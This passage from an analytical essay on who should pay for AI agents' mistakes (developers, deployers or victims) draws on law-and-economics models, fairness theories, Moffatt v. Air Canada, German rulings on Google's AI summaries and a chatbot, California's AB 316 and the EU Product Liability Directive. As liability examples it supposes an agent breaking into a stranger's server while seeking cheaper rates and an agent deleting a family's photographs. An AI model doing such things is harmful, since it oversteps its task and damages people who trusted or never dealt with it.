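For the crashed server, the manufacturer would be the developer, the operator would be the travel company and the victim would be the server's owner. The three economists write the total cost to society as:

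(w × z ÷ r) × p(x, y) × L + w × x + z × y + r

- x and y are what the operator and the victim spend on care each time they do the activity.
- w and z are how much of the activity each of them does.
- p(x, y) is the probability of an accident, which falls as either of them takes more care.
- L is the loss from an accident.
- r is what the manufacturer spends on research.

The first term is the expected loss from accidents, which grows with both activities and shrinks with care and research. The best outcome maximizes the benefits that the operator and the victim get from their activities, minus this total cost.

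Research also appears at the end as a separate cost, not multiplied by w or z, because the manufacturer pays for a discovery once, however often people use the product. In the hotel example, the research costs $300,000, or $0.30 a booking over a million bookings, and saves $400,000. With fewer than 750,000 bookings, the same project would cost more than it saved.

The rule gives operators and victims the right incentive to take care. Each can avoid paying by being careful, so both are careful, even though neither expects to pay for the accidents that remain. The rule also produces the right amount of research. The manufacturer pays for its research, r, and for the whole residual loss, so it keeps spending until the last dollar of research saves one dollar of losses. In this model that happens when r² = w × z × p(x, y) × L, so four times as much use justifies twice as much research.

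Activity levels are too high because careful operators and victims pay nothing for accidents. The manufacturer can correct this for operators by charging for each use. The right fee is (z ÷ r) × p(x, y) × L, the residual loss that one more use adds. For the hotel booking, the fee is $0.40 once the research is done. A developer that already bills deployers by the amount of text its model processes could add such a fee without much trouble. Activity levels would still be too high among victims who have no dealings with the manufacturer or the operator.

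The ability to pass costs on is also the main reason for charging the manufacturer instead of the operator. If the travel company bore the residual loss, it would think harder about how often to use the agent, but it couldn't easily make the developer do more research. A developer that bears the loss can do the research and still discourage overuse through its fees. This argument is weaker if deployers can measure how often each model fails, since they can then pay more for a safer one. The tests on shopping agents suggest that a large deployer could often measure this.

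The model applies only when a human operator can be careful or careless, even if that person only reads warning messages, so it leaves out an agent that works with no human control. It also treats the manufacturer as one firm, so it can't divide the bill between the company that trained a model and another that adapted it. And it assumes that research reduces the value of human care. For example, if the $0.30 of research halved every kind of booking error, the date check would no longer be worth its cost, and dropping it would lower the total to $2.80.

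The result on prices also depends on competition among manufacturers. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) studies a robot maker with no competitors, whose machines run themselves in some conditions and need a human driver in others. The maker and the users take the right amount of care under every combination of negligence and strict liability. But the maker generally sells the wrong number of robots and does too much or too little research, and no combination of rules is always better than the others. Since few companies can train the most advanced models, the real market may lie between this case and full competition.

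Parisi would extend the rule to any third party that controls a risk, such as a toll-road company that maintains the lighting, so the party that pays when nobody was careless need not be the developer. If most of the remaining booking errors came from hotel pages with unclear refund terms, the hotels would pay.

### Whether prices undo the choice

An old objection to all of this is that prices will adjust to any liability rule. Suppose the travel company charges a $5.00 booking fee and the consumer bears the $0.80 residual loss. If the law makes the company bear it instead, the fee rises to $5.80, so the consumer's expected cost is $5.80 either way.

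The objection goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). His example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray and eat a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on whatever arrangement produces the most value overall, whether or not the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage. Similarly, if the travel company bore the residual loss, it could pay the developer $0.30 for research that saves $0.40.

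According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, Coase went on to reject the assumption of free bargaining as unrealistic and to stress the cost of real transactions. Those costs are often prohibitive with AI systems. The server's owner can't bargain with an agent's developer before the crash, because neither knows that the other will be involved. The consumer could in principle bargain but doesn't know the failure rate, and $0.80 is too little to negotiate over. Shavell likewise finds that the liability rule stops mattering for customers only when they know each seller's risk.

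The objection is much stronger between a developer and a deployer, which have a contract and a good idea of the risks. Tsoy (2026) models this relationship in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much to invest in safety itself, and competes for customers. In the main version, the firms bear all accident costs, but the provider still has some reason to invest because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

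Tsoy then makes the provider liable for part of the same accident costs. The provider raises its fees enough to cover its share. Everyone still invests as much in safety and earns the same profit as before.

The developer may also invest too little whichever side is liable, because it pays for the research before negotiating and then has to share the gains. In the hotel example, suppose the developer and the travel company split every gain equally. If the travel company bears the residual loss, the research saves it $0.40 a booking, and the developer can raise its fee by $0.20. If the developer bears the loss, it saves the $0.40 itself, but the travel company negotiates the fee down by $0.20. The developer gains $0.20 either way, so it won't spend $0.30 a booking on the research. It would do so only if it could keep more than three-quarters of the saving.

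This seems to contradict Guerra, Parisi and Pi, who find that charging the manufacturer produces exactly the right amount of research. The results differ because the parties set fees differently in the two models. In Guerra, Parisi and Pi's model, manufacturers compete on price and don't have to share the savings from research in a later negotiation. A developer that charges small deployers a fixed list price is closer to this model, since it keeps the whole $0.40 until it next changes the price, while one that negotiates with a large travel company is closer to Tsoy's.

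Tsoy's result depends on several other assumptions:

- There is one provider, and the firms that use its model are alike. Tsoy argues that adding more providers would lower the fees but not change investment.
- Firms pay by the amount of text processed, and they negotiate the fee together with their own safety investment.
- Accidents are small compared with the value of the market, and more safety training steadily reduces them. Catastrophes are outside the model.
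- The total liability stays the same, and the law only moves it between the provider and the firms.

The last assumption matters most for anyone choosing a rule. If the law moves a loss from consumers or bystanders to the companies, the companies face a new cost and their investment changes. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest depends on the accident costs that safety training can reduce, multiplied by the room for profit. A new liability might double those avoidable costs but cut the room for profit by 10%, because some accidents would happen however good the training was. The incentive would then rise by 80%. If the liability instead cut the room for profit by 60%, the incentive would fall by 20%.

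A legislator who shifts existing liability from deployers to developers may therefore raise fees without improving safety. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms increases investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or deter firms from using AI. The provider also invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay by use, but a flat subscription gives firms no reason to limit their use.

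### Fairness when nobody did wrong

So far we have judged liability rules by how well they keep total costs down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), this kind of economic analysis has historically dominated tort theory. But judges and legislators also care about fairness. Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, separates theories that use liability to pursue public goals, such as deterrence or spreading losses, from theories based on individual rights.

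The classic argument for spreading losses comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). A bottle of Coca-Cola had burst and injured Gladys Escola, and the court upheld her award. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that manufacturers should be liable even without proof of negligence. An injury can be "an overwhelming misfortune to the person injured", Traynor wrote, whereas a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among the public. For the hotel rooms, spreading would turn 1,000 losses of $800 into an extra $0.80 on each of a million bookings.

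An $800 loss is unpleasant but seldom overwhelming, so the argument for spreading losses is weaker for a hotel room than for an injury or a small firm whose server crashes. Victims can sometimes spread a loss themselves by buying insurance, so Shavell thinks risk-spreading gives little reason to prefer either rule where insurance is available. Spreading can also be unfair. If every customer pays the same $0.80, people who book $200 rooms help pay the refunds of people who book $2,000 rooms.

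Traynor also wanted responsibility to fall where it would do most to reduce danger. In *Escola* the manufacturer was the best choice for both aims, but with AI agents the party best able to spread losses can be different from the one best able to prevent them. A card network could spread the cost of wrong bookings over a huge number of purchases, but it can do very little to make an agent read a date correctly. Compensating everyone in full would also remove consumers' reason to check their bookings, since those who never looked would be paid too.

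Another common principle is that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it does. This is close to enterprise liability, the view that a business should bear the losses its activities regularly cause. Sugarman (2020) describes Traynor's support for that view as pragmatic. The principle works well when one business makes the profit and a stranger suffers the harm. In the hotel example, everybody profits. The travel company earns a commission, the developer earns a fee, and the consumer saves time. The hotel did nothing wrong, yet it gains the most from the error itself, since it keeps $800 for an empty room that it may be able to resell.

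In the philosopher Jules Coleman's version of corrective justice, quoted in *Explanation, Human Nature, and Tort Theory*, people who are responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair them. On the most natural reading, a loss that nobody carelessly caused isn't wrongful, so the consumer bears it, as under negligence. This conflicts with loss spreading, which would make a careful company pay, and with manufacturer residual liability, which charges the developer to influence its future conduct, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

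Some theories of fairness do allow strict liability. Shavell mentions the legal scholar George Fletcher, who would impose it on people who expose others to a risk that those others don't impose on them. A travel company that sends an agent across the internet puts the server's owner at risk, and the owner does nothing similar to the travel company. The owner also gets no benefit from the booking and can't influence the agent's price. When a bystander like this is harmed, Fletcher's principle, the profit principle and the economic argument about overuse all favour making one of the businesses pay.

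The consumer with the hotel room has a weaker claim in fairness, because they chose to use the agent and shared in its benefits. The better argument for shifting the $800 loss away from the consumer is economic. Consumers can't tell how often the agent fails, and they have no practical way to pay a developer for the research that would make it fail less.

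## When to charge the business that deploys the AI

When a travel company's AI agent makes a bad booking, the consumer usually complains to the company first, and there are good reasons to make it pay first. The company chose the agent's task and how much freedom to give it, such as letting it charge a card before anybody had confirmed the dates. The developer supplied a general-purpose model and made neither decision. If the company had used the same model only to draft bookings for a clerk to approve, far fewer errors would have reached customers.

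The travel company is also easy to find. Its name is on the confirmation email, it has a contract with the consumer, and it holds most of the records of what went wrong. If the law charged the developer first, each consumer would have to find out whose model the agent ran on.

Deployers also save money on staff, which can lead them to adopt an error-prone AI agent if they don't have to pay for its mistakes. In an invented example, a clerk costs the travel company $6 a booking and gets one $800 booking in 1,000 wrong, while an AI agent costs $1 and gets one in 100 wrong. The company has to refund its clerks' mistakes, so a clerk really costs it $6.80 a booking. If it didn't have to refund the agent's mistakes, it would switch to the agent and save $5.80 a booking. Its customers would then lose an average of $8 a booking, and the total cost would rise from $6.80 to $9. If the company had to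 refund both kinds of mistake, it would keep the clerk until the agent's error rate fell below about 0.7%.

The company that pays first may not bear the loss in the end. The travel company has a contract with the developer and can combine 50 failed bookings into one claim. It can also demand a lower fee or move to another model. How much it recovers depends on the contract, and vendors often cap what they owe.

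### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision against a deployer, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was about a few hundred Canadian dollars. On the day his grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced fare for bereaved relatives. The website's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still apply for that fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not grant the fare once travel was complete.

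Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". Moffatt did not accept the $200 coupon the airline offered.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page and had not followed the proper procedure. It relied on terms in its tariff (its standard conditions) but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

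The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements of it:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to think one part of the website more accurate than another.
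- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's description of an argument the airline never spelled out, though people often quote them as Air Canada's own. Rivers replied that a chatbot is just part of a website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on its site.

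The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Rivers made two C$10 errors in the addition, so by the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

No other court has to follow the decision. The tribunal handles small claims and decided this one on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found the airline careless without any evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot.

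Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The customer's conversation with it took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been following a script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. An airline that produced its test results and tariff could still argue that it had been careful, and *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

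### Google's AI search summaries

In May 2026 Munich's regional court ruled against Google over the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion got a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to dubious business practices. The summaries also connected the publishers with unrelated companies. One source cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

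The publishers complained to Google in early February and were still seeing a similar summary eight days later. They asked the court for an interim injunction to stop the statements but did not claim compensation. They were in effect bystanders, harmed by what Google showed other people who searched.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages becomes liable only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google added that sensible users could see from the links that the content came from other websites and knew not to trust AI blindly.

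The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and structure, including a section of advice for readers, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also saw no reason to extend search engines' special protection to it, because that protection exists so that people can sensibly use the internet, and ordinary links already meet that need.

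The court accepted that users could check the summary by following the links. But a speaker is not normally excused because listeners could have found out that the statement was false. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The summary made sense by itself and carried no notice that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

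The publishers also had nobody else to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. Limiting Google's responsibility would therefore have left a gap in the publishers' protection.

The judgment is narrower than the headlines suggested. The court rejected part of the claim. German law grants this kind of injunction without proof of fault, whereas damages would generally require it. The judges considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained. Since Google both develops and deploys its AI, the court didn't have to say which role made it responsible. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

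Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled for Google in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to summaries that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges found Google had no "decisive influence" over the content. The claim concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than false accusations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reconciles the two rulings on the grounds that the Berlin summaries stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich ones went beyond them.

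A ruling from Hamm, also in May 2026, is more useful for an ordinary deployer. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, had falsely described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked largely autonomously. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the judges found that the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it, because after a complaint it had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. This was another injunction, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final and open to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

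Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees the German courts converging on deployer liability. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and Hamm decisions may point to something like strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells customers. That seems premature as a basis for deciding who should pay for a loss, because the Hamm and Munich cases were about stopping false statements, and the airline in *Moffatt* offered no evidence of care.

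Air Canada, Google and Aesthetify all argued that people could have checked, and all three lost. But a rule that customers never have to check anything would be wasteful, since the consumer's review was one of the best precautions in the hotel example. Whether customers should have to check depends on what they know. A consumer knows which dates they asked for and can compare them with the booking. Moffatt knew only what Air Canada said about its refund policy, so he could only have compared one of the airline's statements with another.

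### When software replaces a worker

Vicarious liability applies even if the employer hired and supervised the employee well. If an Air Canada call-centre worker had carelessly given Moffatt the wrong rule, the airline would probably have had to pay. If a firm could avoid this liability by replacing the worker with software, it would have a reason to do so even when the software was worse, as the travel company did in the clerk example.

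Because an AI system is not a legal person, vicarious liability doesn't cover its mistakes. Rivers avoided the problem by treating the chatbot as part of the website. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed the more general solution that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it just as it would be for the helper.

A legislator who adopts this idea has to decide what counts as a machine's mistake, because vicarious liability covers a worker's wrongs, not every bad outcome. The expert group would hold the technology to the standard for human helpers until it outperforms them, and then to the standard of comparable technology on the market. Under the human standard, the travel company would pay if the agent ignored clear dates, however well the company had tested it, but not if the hotel's page was so confusing that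 a competent clerk would have booked the wrong room too. The company would therefore pay for some of the 1,000 residual failures in a million bookings, and consumers would still bear the rest.

The analogy is flawed because an employer can train a worker, watch how they do the job and dismiss them, while a travel company that rents a model usually can't inspect how it works or retrain it. The developer may also replace the model with a new version that behaves differently, as happened in the mock-store experiment. And software has no reasons of its own to be careful, as a worker who wants to keep their job does, so liability can work only through the companies behind it.

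Employers can't see what a worker is thinking, and the law has never required them to. A deployer can likewise control an AI system without seeing inside it, by writing better instructions, setting spending limits, requiring approval for large purchases or switching to another model. Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false answers without knowing why the model had produced them. But a deployer can't repair the underlying fault, and a filter on the word "specialist" won't prevent false answers on other subjects.

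An AI model may be more like a worker hired from another firm than an employee. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to another firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the firm that hired the crane could tell the driver what to move, but not how to work the controls. A travel company likewise tells a model what to book but has little control over how it interprets a date.

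That reasoning points towards charging the developer, at least for faults in the model itself. But English law sometimes holds more than one party liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two firms vicariously liable for the same worker because both were entitled to control his work. The rented-worker comparison supports charging deployers for what they control, but it is a poor argument for charging only them.

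### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm, but the statute isn't limited to such harm.

The legislature acted without a known case in which the defence had succeeded. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, reported none and gave *Moffatt* as an example of an unsuccessful attempt. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, said they understood the bill's aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence the defendant needed to show that someone else was at fault.

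The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, answers most of that objection. If the hotel booking led to a negligence claim in California, the travel company's position would be roughly this:

| The travel company's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong room by itself | Barred |
| The company took reasonable care | Allowed |
| The consumer would have lost the money anyway (causation) | Allowed |
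| No careful company would have expected this error (foreseeability) | Allowed |
| The developer, the hotel or the consumer was partly at fault | Allowed |

The statute creates no new liability, so the consumer still has to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other claim. Defendants can still blame each other, as vendors and employers do in disputes over hiring software.

Foreseeability will probably cause the most dispute. Suppose the agent breaks into a stranger's server while looking for a cheaper rate. The travel company can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do this. It can say that no careful company would have expected the break-in, which is almost the same argument. That defence will become harder to make as more incidents like the fitness booking in Australia become public.

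### Small firms, opaque models and shared errors

The strongest practical objection to strict liability is that it could drive small firms out of the market or make them give up AI that would have served their customers well. A two-person travel agency can't run thousands of test bookings, and a few large refunds could wipe out its profit for the year. If testing costs $50,000 however many bookings a firm handles, it adds $0.05 a booking for a company with a million bookings and $25 for one with 2,000.

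Small firms are already liable for their employees' mistakes, and they don't have to build every AI system themselves. A travel agency can buy a finished booking service from a supplier that has tested it and accepts responsibility for errors. It can also limit the AI agent to refundable rooms, or have a person approve any purchase above $200. Exempting small firms would leave the loss with their customers, who are usually even less able to test an AI system. A better concession is to expect less testing from small firms under a negligence rule, but still require low-cost safeguards such as a confirmation step.

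Deployers also object that they can't explain or predict what an opaque model will do. This is a good reason not to blame them for every strange output, but they can measure how often a model fails without understanding why. Härting warns that the "black box problem" generally won't protect deployers under German competition law if they can sufficiently influence the system. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence, and the judges gave the argument no weight.

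Errors are harder to deal with when they affect every business that uses the same model. Suppose 5,000 travel agencies use one model and each makes 2,000 bookings a year. A faulty update spoils one extra booking in every 1,000, at a loss of $800 each. Each agency loses $1,600 a year, and together they lose $8 million. If working around the fault costs each agency $2,000, none will. The developer could repair the model for $200,000, but under pure deployer liability it owes the consumers nothing.

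The agencies could complain, claim the money back or leave for a competitor, but an agency with two extra failures a year may put them down to chance, and few firms would sue over $1,600. There is therefore reason to doubt that charging deployers will by itself get the model repaired. That still doesn't justify leaving the loss with consumers, who see even less of the pattern than the agencies do.

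### Signs that charging the deployer isn't working

Deployer liability works only if customers claim. Moffatt waited about 15 months after the flights for a decision worth a few hundred dollars, and many customers would have given up. The date check in the hotel example costs $0.50 a booking and saves $0.80, so the travel company has reason to drop the check if it refunds fewer than five-eighths of the failed bookings. A regulator can detect missing refunds by comparing the errors in a company's logs with the refunds it paid. Automatic refunds would help more than higher liability that few customers enforce.

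Another bad sign is that warnings increase but errors don't fall. The Munich judges noted that Google's summaries carried no sign that they might be unreliable, so some deployers will conclude that telling users to check everything will protect them. A warning to compare the dates with their own request is useful to consumers, but a warning to verify the company's own refund policy only gives them work that the company could do more easily.

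Sometimes there is no separate business to charge. A consumer may use an agent directly from the developer's app, which makes the developer the deployer too, as Google was in Munich. Or a hobbyist may run a freely available model on a home computer and damage a stranger's server. The hobbyist chose the task and how much autonomy to give the model, but may have no money, no insurance and no contract that allows them to recover anything from the developer.

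A fault in the model itself causes the same error at many unrelated deployers around the same date, even though their instructions and tools differ, and the error disappears when they go back to the earlier version. If only one travel company has the problem, the cause is more likely to be its own set-up, and charging it makes sense. The developer can often make this comparison if it collects reports from all its customers, but a single travel company can't, because it sees only its own failures.

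## When to charge the developer of the model

Charging deployers works badly when the fault is in the model itself. The faulty update cost the 5,000 travel agencies $8 million in total, but no single agency lost enough to do anything about it. A developer that had to pay the whole $8 million would spend the $200,000 needed to repair the model.

The developer is also better placed than any single agency to notice the fault. It decides how to train the model, how long to test it and when to release it. It can also spread an $8 million loss over the agencies' ten million bookings, which comes to $0.80 per booking.

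Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Lior also thinks courts can often assign liability without looking inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer when a hotel is booked for the wrong date, because the model is only one possible source of the error.

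### Uses the developer can't foresee

The usual objection to charging developers is that they can't foresee everything their customers will do with a general-purpose model. The same model may book hotels, summarize medical notes and write dialogue for a video game, and the developer can't test it for every job.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. A developer can't predict that its model will confuse two dates on one hotel's page, but it knows that shopping agents sometimes buy the wrong thing. This weakens the objection that the developer couldn't have foreseen the mistake. The objection is much stronger when a deployer does something unusual, such as calculating drug doses with a model whose terms forbid medical use.

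Deployers may also become careless if the developer pays for everything. In the hotel example, the travel company's date check costs $0.50 a booking and prevents $0.80 of losses. Suppose the developer refunds every failed booking and charges all 5,000 agencies the same fee. An agency that drops the check saves $0.50 a booking, and the fee spreads the extra $0.80 of losses across all 5,000 agencies. A legislator can avoid this by excusing the developer when the deployer left out a reasonable precaution.

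Developers also argue that they receive only a small part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million, bring users another $60 million in benefits, and cause $15 million of harm to strangers. Releasing it would leave society $55 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million, so it wouldn't release the model.

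The argument is sound but limited, and it supports a subsidy better than it supports making strangers pay. American vaccine makers were in a similar position in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several of them out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by setting up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. AI developers could also charge users more, an option the example leaves out. Users who gain $60 million could easily pay the extra $5 million, though a developer may struggle to collect it from people who use the model for free.

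### Does liability slow innovation?

The best evidence on how liability affects research spending comes from older industries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs for American manufacturers were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high.

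Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) studies a case much closer to an AI developer's position. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon, a DuPont material. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but at great expense, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices. Patents for the materials barely changed, so the harm was to the suppliers' customers.

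An AI developer likewise sells one general-purpose product to many industries, and it could refuse to serve the riskiest ones. But DuPont lost little by leaving the implant market, which was a tiny part of its business, while a developer that stopped supplying every business that might sue would have few customers left.

Galasso and Luo's earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found by contrast that inventors patented fewer medical devices when American states limited what doctors and hospitals could owe their patients. This is probably because doctors who face less liability have less need for safer equipment. The finding suggests that charging deployers can encourage developers to do research, as long as deployers can tell which products are safer.

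None of this shows how much liability AI developers can bear before they cut back on research, but it does suggest that the amount and predictability of liability matter more than whether developers are liable at all. A developer should also delay a model's release if another month of testing would prevent more harm than that month's use of the model is worth.

Liability may well favour large companies. Defending one complicated lawsuit might cost a few million dollars regardless of the defendant's size. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not survive it. Insurance can reduce this difference if insurers are willing to sell it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, strict liability for agents would discourage people from using them unless companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

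Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Their developers can't see how people use them, can't repair every copy, and collect no fee that could cover future claims. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model hosted by a cloud company and the agent harms another business. Charging the developer for harm from every later use could end free releases. Yet only the developer could have tested the model before releasing it, and a release can't be undone. A reasonable compromise is to hold open developers to a duty of care at the time of release and to charge businesses for the harm they later cause with the model.

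### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction made the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 law unless they are substantially modified, which can happen through a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A routine bug fix wouldn't normally count, because a substantial modification generally has to create a new hazard or increase the risk.

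The directive settles an old argument by making software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Information is still not a product, and in *Krone* (2021), a case under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not defective. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is more like that tip or a fault in a machine.

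Several companies can be liable for the same AI agent. A travel company that offers the agent under its own name would be its manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside would normally be the manufacturer of a component. An injured person can claim against the developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the cause was the agent's design or the travel company's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control also becomes a manufacturer, but it isn't liable for damage related to parts it didn't change. If the developer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

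A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show carelessness. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe, and releasing a better model doesn't prove that the old one was defective.

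**Proving the claim.** Suppose a family asks an AI agent to tidy a private laptop, and it deletes ten years of photographs. The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
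- The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. Those rules can include a legal duty to keep logs.
- Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of this kind is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. It doesn't have to explain how the model works.

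The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

**Defences.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence for software or updates it still controls, and it usually still controls a model hosted in the cloud. A court can reduce the award if the user was careless, but not because a hacker was involved.

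The most important defence for developers is probably that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the developer's own ignorance is no excuse. Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how the court describes the defect. It could describe the defect broadly, as the known tendency of agents to delete the wrong files, or narrowly, as the particular flaw that deleted a user's photographs, which perhaps nobody could have found. EU member states may also remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

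**Recoverable harm.** Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Assuming that a defect in the agent caused each loss, the results would be roughly these:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $800 for the wrong hotel room | No | Purely financial loss |
| Family photographs with no backup | Yes | Private data |
| The same photographs with a free backup | Usually no | The family can restore them at no cost |
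| A freelancer's client files | No | Data used for work, even if only partly |
| A ruined laptop used for work and family life | Yes | Property not used only for work |
| A company's crashed server | No | The owner isn't a natural person |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes | Personal injury |

The consumer with the hotel room would therefore lose under the directive even with perfect evidence against the developer. A second difficulty is that the directive is about safety, and an agent that books the wrong dates is unfit for its purpose but not unsafe. The directive does not change contract law, so the consumer can still claim against the travel company.

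The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the travel company builds such a model into a commercial agent, the travel company, not the model's makers, is liable for the model's defects. Software supplied in exchange for money, or in most cases for personal data, counts as commercial. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services.

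Many countries were slow to write the national laws that the directive depends on. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. A directive binds governments, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a private developer.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims over AI, for any kind of loss that national law already covered. That could have helped businesses and, in some countries, people who had lost only money. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most other questions of AI liability, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach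 to AI Liability* explains.

### American courts and chatbots as products

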